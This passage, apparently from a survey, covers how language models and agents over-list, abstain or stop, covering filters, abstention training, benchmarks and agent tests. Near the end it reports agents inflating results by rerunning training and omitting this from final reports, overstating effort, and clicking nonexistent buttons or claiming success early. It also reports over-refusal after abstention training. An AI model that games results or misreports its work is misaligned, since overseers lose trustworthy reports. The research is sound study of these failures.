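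Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most critical test so far in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* At strict targets, the filter often returned an empty answer, which the usual measure counts as correct. When they set the cut-off on GPT-4's claims and applied it to Qwen3-4B's, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in maths. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also broke the guarantee. Adding similar false claims to the labelled data could restore it, but then many more answers were empty.

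That is a serious problem for lists, where the false items are usually plausible. The audit also gave the models source documents, so it probably understates how hard closed-book scoring is. It found that small models that compare a claim with a source did as well as large models asked for their confidence, but a closed-book answer has no source to compare. The paper reports that the small models used over 100 times less computation, although its own estimates for equal amounts of text give about 29 times less for the large model it names.

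*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) has the model replace a weak claim with a vaguer one, and *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) reports that in long answers this can work better than deleting the claim. A biography can say "in the 1940s" instead of a doubtful date, but in a list of ring colours, "white" has no useful vaguer version. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) extends conformal prediction to summaries. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) deals with arguments in which one claim depends on another. Such dependence matters less for lists of separate names.

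### Letting a program work through the list

These methods mostly shorten a draft. EVE, the method in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026), is also meant to find what the first draft missed. It asks a model up to four differently worded questions about the same document and combines the answers. The model then votes on each candidate several times. Finally, an ordinary program has the model write about every combination of the approved items.

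They tested it on 100 patents, from which a model had to list components such as sensors and actuators for a safety analysis. In the last stage, models without the ordered skeleton stopped after describing about four unsafe situations per patent. With it, they covered 111 on average, because the program ended only after going through every combination. These counts don't show that all 111 were correct or useful.

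The first two stages give a clearer measure of quality. Asking four questions instead of one raised recall from 65.6% to 92.1% but cut precision from 57.3% to 16.9%, partly because the model gave the same component several names. After four votes per candidate, precision was 73.8% and recall was 81.4%. The method never reached the two peaks the paper describes, 92% recall and 73.8% precision, at the same time.

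EVE assumes that the document contains every correct answer, so the model has another chance to find an item with each question and can check the text each time it votes. In closed-book recall, the model relies on the same weights both to answer and to vote. Repeated questions will not produce an item the model never learned, and a wrong association may win every vote.

Chen and Fleming's proof that omissions fall exponentially also assumes that attempts are independent. If each question had an independent 65.6% chance of finding an item, two questions would find 88% of the items and four would find 98.6%. The measured figures were 87.8% and 92.1%, so some items were evidently hard to find however the question was worded, even with the document available.

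A skeleton could still help when the request supplies one, as with a list of award winners for each year from 2017 to 2022. The program would stop after the last year, but the model would need a way to leave a year blank. Usman's experiment with compulsory fields showed that many models otherwise make up an answer.

### False items removed, true items lost and cost

The table compares the methods using averages from each method's own tests. The first row gives results for the early stopping of biographies described above, using the rule that stops when mismatch rises by 30%.

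| Method and test | False items | True items | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, Llama 2 70B biographies | 88% removed | 65% lost | Three extra biographies |
| Two-step verification, Llama 65B, Wikidata lists | 77% removed | 36% lost | Four calls |
| Verification with comparison, Llama 65B biographies | 52% removed | 5% lost | Three calls, plus about two per question |
| Conformal filter at 80%, GPT-4 biographies | About half of all claims removed | Included in the same figure | About 13 calls |
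| EVE, component lists from patents | About 41% fewer than one question gives | About 24% more | Four calls, plus four per candidate |

These methods were tested on different models and tasks, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them. EVE is the only method here with a clear gain in true items on a listing task, and it had access to the document. Among the closed-book methods, early stopping removed the largest measured share of false items but also lost the most true ones. Verification with comparison best balanced removing false items against keeping true ones, but it was tested on a model from 2023. The chemistry results give little reason to expect it to work as well for current models on obscure facts.

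Selective database lookups may be a better use of the same amount of computation. In Polat and colleagues' test, the database check needed 1.75 model calls per answer, less than half as many as the four-step check, and 17 lookups per 100 answers. For a list, a lookup can confirm or reject each item, but it can find missing items only if the database can return the whole list, and then the user has little need for the model to recall it.

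## Training models to abstain

Training a model to abstain changes its weights so that it declines when it lacks the knowledge to answer, whereas filters and verification steps have to run again on every answer. This training might connect the model's internal signals of missing knowledge to what it writes. For a single question, the model only has to write "I don't know". A list needs partial abstention, such as "I can name four and no more", which is harder to reward.

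### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Ordinary instruction tuning pairs each question with its correct answer, even if the model never learned that answer in pretraining. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that this teaches models to guess, so their method sorts the questions before tuning.

1. Ask the pretrained model every question in the training set once.
2. Put the questions it gets right in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set.
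3. Write out each question with its correct answer, then ask whether the model is sure. Add "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one.
4. Fine-tune the model on these texts.

The main version therefore keeps the answer and adds a statement of doubt. Only a variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. When listing ring colours, a model trained on the main version would write "white" as the sixth before saying it was unsure.

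Asking each question once is a crude test of knowledge. On a four-option multiple-choice exam, about a quarter of blind guesses would be right and be labeled "I am sure". A second version asks each question ten times and labels the half with the least consistent answers as unsure, so half the questions get that label however much the model knows.

The researchers compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on three small models from 2023. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and measured how well the ranking put correct answers first. Their method did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the gain was large only for the biggest model, LLaMA 13B. On exam questions from subjects that model hadn't trained on, its ranking scored 77.4 out of 100, against 67.4 with ordinary fine-tuning.

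They also report higher accuracy on the questions the model answered. That measure can't show whether a model abstains too often, since a model that answers one easy question correctly and refuses the rest gets a perfect score.

### What a model learns from unfamiliar examples

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why relabelling works. During fine-tuning, a model has trouble learning the separate answer to each unfamiliar question. It can reduce its training error more easily by learning what kind of response such questions usually get, and it then falls back on that response for new unfamiliar questions.

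They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The resulting model still favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whichever letter was right.

Researchers trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as the questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they weren't matched to unfamiliar questions, and its refusals didn't depend on how familiar a question was. So including enough refusals in the training data isn't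 sufficient, because they also have to be attached to questions that the particular model can't answer.

This suggests one cause of over-listing. Suppose the training data contains complete lists, written by people, that include names the model can't recall. The model may then learn to write a plausible name whenever it can't recall a real one. If each list ended after the last name the model could recall, it might learn to stop instead. Kang and colleagues didn't test lists, but they describe the same effect in longer text, where training a model on unfamiliar details leads it to invent details.

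### Putting a price on wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer therefore has to decide what an abstention is worth. Let $r$ be the reward for a true answer, $c$ the penalty for a false one and $a$ the reward for abstaining. An answer with probability $p$ of being true earns $pr-(1-p)c$ on average, which is more than abstaining earns when

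$$p>\frac{a+c}{r+c}$$

With $r=1$ and $a=0$, this is the same threshold as for adding an item to a list. The table gives the thresholds for rewards used in training. The last four rows come from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of rewards for abstention.

| Reward scheme | True answer | "I don't know" | False answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang, abstention punished like an error | +2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
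| Kang, neutral abstention | +2 | 0 | −3 | 60% |
| TruthRL, right or wrong | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| TruthRL, small penalty for abstaining | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| TruthRL, neutral abstention | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| TruthRL, bonus for abstaining | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 75% |

Kang and colleagues' models behaved as the formula predicts, at least in direction. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed at random under the first scheme and abstained under the second.

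TruthRL doesn't need to measure the model's confidence. It has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Right answers score +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. If eight attempts produce two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.25. Abstentions score above that, so training makes them more likely. With four right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. Training therefore favors abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which is how the 50% threshold arises in practice.

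### What the reward changed

Wei and colleagues trained two 2024 models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. The table gives the closed-book averages over all four sets. Subtracting the shares of right and wrong answers from 100% gives the share of abstentions.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
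| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Neutral abstention | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with "I don't know" labels | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
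| Neutral abstention | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two reinforcement-learning rows for each model differ only in the reward, so comparing them provides the direct test that Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading lacked. The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention in both models, which had each abstained on about 15% of questions beforehand. The benchmarks that developers use to compare models aren't training rewards, but this is good evidence that the incentive works as Kalai and colleagues describe once it enters training.

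With neutral abstention, Llama gave 61% fewer wrong answers than before training, and its share of right answers fell by only about one percentage point. Qwen gave 79% fewer wrong answers but lost 18% of its right ones.

The result looks less impressive compared with a model that never answers. Wei and colleagues score a model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones, so a model that always says "I don't know" scores zero. After training, Llama scored 10.5 and Qwen 5.7. On the hardest of the four sets, both still scored below zero.

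Some of the drop in errors can also come from better answers. Wei and colleagues separately tested the model on questions that ask it to compare two things named in the prompt. Wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the drop came from more right answers. A blind guess on such a question has a 50% chance of being right, so under this reward the model gains nothing by abstaining.

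### Refusing questions the model could answer

A model trained to abstain may also refuse questions it would have answered correctly. For example, Qwen answered 21.3% of questions correctly after fine-tuning on correct answers alone. The label method, which replaces some of those answers with "I don't know", cut this by more than half, to 9.8%.

Llama's results show why counting refusals isn't enough. It abstained about equally often after training with labels and after training with neutral abstention, but it gave 19.9% correct answers with labels and 31.0% with neutral abstention. The labels led it to refuse more questions it could have answered and to answer more it couldn't. Refusals explain only part of the difference, because fine-tuning on correct answers had already reduced Llama's accuracy by seven points.

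(Wei and colleagues call this baseline R-Tuning, but it differs from the original. They asked each training question 256 times, and if no attempt was right, they replaced the answer with "I don't know".)

One way to judge whether the model trained with neutral abstention refused too much is to compare it with the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward, which answers nearly everything. For Llama, answering an additional 48.5% of questions added 5.7 percentage points of right answers and 42.8 points of wrong ones, so only about 12% of the extra answers were right. For Qwen, the figure was 15%. The comparison is rough because these are different models after training, but the figures would be far higher if the refused questions were mostly ones the model had a better than even chance of getting right.

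The threshold can also be set too high. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining when they trained Llama to answer with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed about one point of right answers and 7.5 points of wrong ones. Raising it again to 75% removed 6.1 points of right answers and only 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the answers lost in that second step were right, as one would expect for answers with a confidence between 50% and 75%.

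Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward gives the best balance. But their score also counts an abstention as zero, which favours a model trained with that reward. If the score gave each abstention half a point, as it might in medicine, the model trained with the bonus would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The choice of reward should probably depend on how the model will be used.

Over-refusal can spread to subjects outside the training data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama originally got 83.0% right. After training with "I don't know" labels on factual questions, it abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. Fine-tuning on correct factual answers alone cut its score to 16.3%, so most of the drop isn't due to the labels. The model trained by reinforcement learning with neutral abstention got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

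### Reasoning training can undo it

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and other problems with checkable answers. The Llama and Qwen results suggest that this training should make models worse at abstaining if the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline or qualify. Some have no known answer, some leave out necessary information, and others rest on a false premise or outdated facts. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in maths and science, the subjects that this training covers. Larger models were hardly better than small ones.

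*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to explicitly refuse when it isn't. Llama 3.1 8B failed in a similar way on facts it hadn't learned.

Many of these questions are unanswerable for everyone, whereas a closed-book question usually has an answer that the model doesn't know. A list can involve either kind. There is no sixth Olympic ring colour to name, but a model that has named four colours and forgotten red is missing an answer that others could easily give. Training a model to abstain on one kind of question may not help with the other.

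### Leaving out part of an answer

Relabelling is simple when the model can't recall any of the answer. When it can recall only part of a biography, the example needs a new target text that keeps those facts and omits the others, and Kang and colleagues point out that such texts are expensive to collect. Lists should be easier, because software can delete the items the model fails to recall and put the end token after the last remaining one. But if most of the shortened lists have three or four items, the model could learn to stop at that length regardless of how many items it can recall.

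Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train models to write biographies and describe the plots of books and films. Each true claim earned 2 points and each false one lost 3, so a claim was worth including if it had more than a 60% chance of being true.

Checking every fact against outside sources was too slow to do throughout training, so the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. It was built from Llama 2 7B and lacked information about many facts. When they trained it on text by GPT-3.5, many of the details unfamiliar to it were true, so it learned to give unfamiliar details high scores, including invented ones. When they trained it on text by Llama 2 7B instead, the unfamiliar details were mostly false, and it learned to score them low.

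| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5 text | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2 text | 64% | 80% |

The text from the model trained with the more cautious reward is close to what partial abstention should look like. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the fine-tuned model set the story in a fictional town called Eastport and named the two sisters. The more cautious model wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

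#### Does a short answer earn the reward by itself?

At the start of training, 47% of facts are true, so the average fact in a biography earns 2 × 0.47 − 3 × 0.53, or about −0.65 points. Deleting facts at random would raise the total, and an empty page would score zero, which is better than the average biography. A model could therefore improve its reward for a while just by writing less.

The trained model did more than cut facts at random, which would have removed true facts along with false ones. It gave at least as many true facts as before. If the number of true facts had stayed the same, the percentages in the table would mean that false facts fell by half in biographies and by about 80% in plots. Once 64% of the facts are true, further random cuts would also lower the reward, because the average fact earns 0.2 points.

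Part of the gain may come from vagueness. "Two elderly sisters living together" is true and safe, and it gets the same reward as a specific detail. A model that learned mainly to be vague would have learned little about when to end a list of names, which leaves little room for vagueness.

#### Stopping without saying why

A reward for each item would make a list end earlier if the model tried several lengths. Suppose it samples two lists of ring colours, one that stops after four true colours and one that adds two false ones, white and orange, to the same four. If each true colour earns a point and each false one loses a point, the first list scores 4 and the second scores 2. Training then makes the first list more likely and the second less likely. Both lists contain the four true colours, so the effects on those colours roughly cancel out. The main change is that, after the fourth colour,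 the model becomes more likely to stop and less likely to write white.

The reader of that list still can't tell that red is missing. Users can see when a model answers "I don't know", but a list that stops without comment looks complete. A reward that counts only items gives no credit for a sentence such as "I can name four and no more", so training doesn't encourage it. A developer who wanted it would have to reward the statement separately, for example by treating it as one more claim that can be true or false. A grader could easily check it for the ring colours, because the total is known.

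#### From single questions to lists

None of these three projects tested whether a model that has learned to decline single questions also stops a list in the right place. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on a dataset not used in training, and Wei and colleagues did the same with three sets of factual questions and one of maths problems, but each question called for one answer. Kang and colleagues rewarded partial abstention directly, and trained and tested each model on the same kind of text.

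There are two reasons to doubt that learning to abstain would also teach a model to end a list. The known refusal signals respond to unfamiliar names at the start of a reply, but a model that has to end a list usually recognises the subject. In Luo and colleagues' tests on long answers, training to abstain did much worse than training to leave out doubtful claims.

### How often current models guess

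In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions. It penalises wrong answers but not refusals. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It excludes correct answers, including lucky guesses.

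In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort and the Gemini models at high effort. All of these rates were measured on single questions, so a low rate is at best a hint that a model would stop a list when it runs out of true items.

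A model with a low hallucination rate can also know less than other models. The next table breaks down the results for four models. Some figures are estimates calculated from the firm's accuracy, hallucination and net scores.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Refused or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |
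| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | about 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% |

When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. It still gets fewer questions wrong overall than Claude Opus 5.5, because it answers more of them correctly. The benchmark subtracts one point for a wrong answer and adds one for a right answer, and under this scoring Fable leads Carbon 67 to 54. If it deducted three points for a wrong answer, Fable, Carbon and Argon would all score between 42 and 44, and Opus would score about 13.

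The rate is also a poor guide to progress between versions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and refuses 20. Its rate is 50%. Its successor correctly answers six of the questions the first model refused, and nothing else changes. The successor has 20 wrong answers and 14 refusals, so its rate is 59%, although it makes no more errors. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean it gives more false answers.

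Some changes are too large for that explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. Better knowledge alone would tend to raise the rate, so GPT-6 Astra must be much more likely to decline to answer.

Google's models lost some accuracy and then regained it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon answered 50% of questions correctly on the older version of the benchmark, five points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its hallucination rate there was 15%. Carbon then beat Argon's accuracy by ten points on the new version, and its hallucination rate was lower than that of any model except Argon at the time. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort, so more reasoning apparently made it more likely to give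 a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

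## Tests of agents that search, plan and report

A model that can't answer a question from memory could look up the answer if it had the tools. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. It might search the web, run code or fill in a form, then use the result to choose its next step, until it submits an answer or reports that it can't finish.

An agent with a search tool can keep looking after it has listed every item it can recall, so it has to judge whether another search is likely to find enough to be worth running. It also has to distinguish an item it hasn't found yet from one that doesn't exist, a difficulty that Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues stress in *DeepSearchQA* (2026).

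The Good–Turing estimate could help an agent decide when to stop searching. Suppose it has found qualifying films 50 times, counting repeats, and only one film has been found just once. If later searches resemble the earlier ones, about one in 50 further finds will be a new film, so the list is probably close to complete. But a differently worded search might find films that the earlier ones could not.

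### Complete lists from the web

DeepSearchQA has 900 questions in 17 fields. One asks for every country that had between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85% in World Bank data for 2023. The answer to each question is either a single item or a set of items. Another model compares each submitted item with the reference answer.

The table gives results for eight of the paper's ten systems. The column for partly complete answers is 100% minus the other categories, and the last column is calculated from the first two.

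| System | Complete, nothing false | Complete, with false extras | Some items missing | Nothing correct | Share of complete answers with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66% | 10% | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65% | 8% | 13% | 14% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 59% | 7% | 14% | 20% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 57% | 10% | 21% | 13% | 15% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44% | 12% | 24% | 20% | 21% |
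| o4 Mini Deep Research | 40% | 8% | 28% | 24% | 16% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24% | 4% | 21% | 51% | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 13% | 2% | 14% | 71% | 13% |

The ten systems differ enormously in how often they find every correct item, but much less in how often they add a false one when they do. Of the answers that included every correct item, between 10% and 21% also included something false, depending on the system. This is the benchmark's closest measure of over-listing, but it is imperfect. Gupta and colleagues scored only final answers, so an agent may have picked up a false item before it found the last true one. The figures also include single-answer questions to which an agent gave two candidates, such as Canberra and Sydney for the capital of Australia.

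Every system left something out more often than it padded a complete answer. A missing item doesn't prove that the agent stopped too early, but in one published example it seems to have done so. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that apparently held all the airport data it needed, said it couldn't open the file, and stopped. Google's agent found the same data, kept looking elsewhere and got part of the answer. The paper's example of a "stopping criterion failure" is less convincing because the error was in filtering. GPT-5 Pro listed the right group of botanists but didn't remove those who had held a certain professorship.

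Newer models do better. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested Claude Opus 5 with a limit of 25 search turns. The model scored 77.0%, again counting only complete answers with no extras. The search tools differed from those in the January tests, which may explain part of the gain.

#### Tables with hundreds of facts

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 200 larger tasks, in which an agent has to fill in a table from the web. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025, which takes 533 rows. A table counts as a success only if it matches the reference completely. The best system succeeded 5.1% of the time, and people working alone succeeded on 20% of a small sample of tasks. The average success rate in 2025 was 2.39% on *DeepWideSearch*, which adds multi-step reasoning to the same kind of task.

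An agent fails a table if even one cell is wrong, so success rates are a poor measure of stopping. The precision and recall of individual cells are more useful. The last column below divides recall by precision to estimate roughly how many cells an agent filled in for every 100 the table needed.

| Model, working as a single agent | Searches per task | Precision | Recall | Cells filled per 100 needed |
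|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.2 | 67% | 55% | 82 |
| Kimi K2 | 10.8 | 65% | 51% | 79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13.3 | 63% | 50% | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 63% | 48% | 76 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking | 22.1 | 61% | 45% | 74 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, no thinking | 8.0 | 65% | 45% | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.9 | 57% | 37% | 65 |

These 2025 agents wrote tables that were too short, and about a third or more of what they wrote was wrong. People doing the same kind of task consulted 44 web pages on average and took more than two hours. The agents opened one to six pages, although they also read summaries in the search results. Some of the missing cells have other causes, such as a full context window or a refusal to print so much text.

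More searching didn't reliably help. Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, ran almost three times as many searches with thinking as without it, but its recall stayed at 45%.

Agents can also fall back on memory when a search fails. One task was to find the entrance fees of US national parks in June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro found nothing for the Everglades and entered $15, which was wrong, instead of marking the figure as unavailable. This is ordinary closed-book confabulation during a search task, and the empty table cell probably made it more likely.

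### When another search stops paying

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) gives the clearest figures on diminishing returns. The study had Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine, answer 200 questions after a fixed number of searches.

| Searches allowed | Correct answers | Gain from the last search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | |
| 1 | 34.0% | 15.5 points |
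| 2 | 43.0% | 9.0 points |
| 3 | 46.0% | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 47.0% | 1.0 point |

If each search counts as a loss of 2% of the value of a correct answer, the best fixed policy is to stop after three searches. Letting Search-R1 choose when to stop was only slightly better than always searching three times. It averaged 2.6 searches and answered 46.5% of questions correctly.

The model made 27.3% of its searches when it could already have given the correct answer. On 60 questions, these extra searches only wasted effort, but on 10 others the model went on to give a wrong answer. Stopping at the best point on every question would have raised its accuracy to 51.5%. No real agent could match that, because the calculation uses the correct answers to decide when to stop.

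*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in six agents on harder questions. The agents often found useful evidence early, then ran many more searches that found little. Accuracy depended more on how much of the relevant evidence an agent had retrieved than on how many searches it ran. The best agents also repeated themselves far less.

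This partly fits the first mark of exhaustion, that true items come first. But the late searches mostly add nothing, whereas the late lines of a closed-book list add falsehoods. An agent that searches too long mainly wastes money if it leaves the poor results out of its answer.

Other agents stop too soon. *HALT* (2026) uses a separate verifier to check whether an agent has found evidence for every part of a question. An agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model stopped before meeting that standard on 51%, 64% and 79% of questions in three datasets. The verifier may have missed some evidence, so these rates are probably upper estimates. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write documentation, cites an earlier test in which search agents answered without sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. It also cites work suggesting that models may stop after a familiar number of turns, as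 they might end a list at a familiar length.

An agent's statement that it has searched enough is poor evidence that it has. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shop on sites that steer them towards certain products. Agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, and every time it bought something acceptable from page 1 of 88 while the best product was on a later page. The site controlled the order of the results, so this test is harsher than most searches, but it shows that the agent took little account of the 87 pages it hadn't seen when it decided to stop.

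Search agents make both errors found in lists, omission and over-listing, and they also waste searches. The evidence for the second mark, that errors start at a point that depends on the subject, is weak. To test for it, researchers would have to record when an agent found each item and whether the false items came after the last true one.

### Tasks that cannot be completed

If a task needs a payment tool that the agent doesn't have, the agent can't complete it by searching more, and should say so. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 tasks of this kind from four existing benchmarks.

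1. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt solvable tasks and recorded which tools each successful run used.
2. For each task, they identified the tools that every successful run had in common.
3. They removed those tools and gave the task to nine models.

Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools. Each model had explicit instructions to judge first whether it could do the task, and to reply with a stop signal if a required tool was missing. The agents were therefore free to stop, which is the third mark.

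The models often continued with impossible tasks instead of stopping. Across the four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 continued on an average of 23.5% of them and Qwen3.5 9B on 73.9%. Rates were highest on the long customer-service tasks of τ-bench, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued 99.1% of the time. Continuing used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping.

Models that were good at solvable tasks weren't necessarily good at stopping. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 59.6% of the original tasks, more than any other model (GPT-5.5 completed 51.1%), but continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones. Larger models weren't consistently better at stopping either. Larger Qwen3.5 models generally continued less often than smaller ones, but Llama 3.1 405B continued more often than the 70B version.

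#### Continuing is not always inventing

Cheng and colleagues count a model as continuing whenever it doesn't give the stop signal. Some replies counted this way are harmless. The largest Qwen3.5 model sometimes suggested outside tools the user could try, and Llama 3.1 405B offered partial answers or conditional advice. A user might well prefer such a reply to a bare refusal.

More worryingly, in 91 of 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand, the model gave a final answer without using any of the required tools. They say these answers were correct and suspect that the models had memorised them from public benchmarks.

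The paper reports that GPT-5.5 correctly completed 223 impossible tasks, but 223 is also the total number on which it continued, and the two counts match for the other models too. Some of these continuations must have failed, because the paper gives an average cost for the failed ones. So it is unclear how many of the answers came from memory and how many the models made up.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes how agents invent things when they operate a website or program. Agents clicked buttons that didn't exist, put information in the wrong fields, skipped steps they couldn't perform, or reported success too early. In every scenario they could have told the user about the problem or ended the task, and sometimes the text they had just read plainly contradicted what they did or reported.

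Neither test shows whether the agents' early steps were sounder than their later ones. An experiment could check this by removing a tool needed for the second step in some runs and for the tenth step in others. If agents worked correctly until they reached the missing tool and then started making things up, the failure would closely resemble a list that continues with false items after the true ones run out.

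### Reports of finished work

An agent can also fail to finish a task and then write a report that hides the failure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes the clearest recent case. The researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent method devised by people that neither agent had seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

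On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure was 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training and excluding improvements from unsuitable tactics. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs. Results vary a little by chance, so the best of several runs makes a method look better than it is. Both agents had recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). It mentioned them in its final report only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol left its own repeats out of its report entirely.

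The reports also barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on, and described the new methods in detail even though those methods did little. Owen and Bye say that the accounts misled by leaving things out, rather than by saying anything directly untrue.

This resembles over-listing in that the agents filled the remaining time with worthless runs after they ran out of useful ideas. The task also allowed them to give up. But a model that adds a sixth ring colour may have no clear sign that the colour is wrong, while these agents had the relevant facts in their own working and left them out of the report. The first mark doesn't apply well to such a report, since the order of its statements matters less than what is missing.

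Two agents and one research task are too few to show how common this is. The failures reported by Wong and colleagues include a smaller example, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to list the economic growth of each country in sub-Saharan Africa. It ran one search and opened one page, which had figures for the whole region. It then correctly reported that it had failed, but overstated its effort by saying this was "after several attempts".

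### Missing knowledge or pressure to finish

An agent may invent a result because it doesn't realise that something is missing, or because the task pushes it to produce a result anyway. Researchers can't use success rates to distinguish these causes, so they have to hold one constant and change the other.

Usman's experiment with compulsory fields kept the input the same and changed only the form of the answer. Cheng and colleagues also tested pairs of models, which allows a similar comparison. In each pair, a planner broke the task down and identified what it required, then an executor used the tools. The table shows how often models went ahead with an impossible task.

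| Model | Working alone | As planner, with another model as executor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
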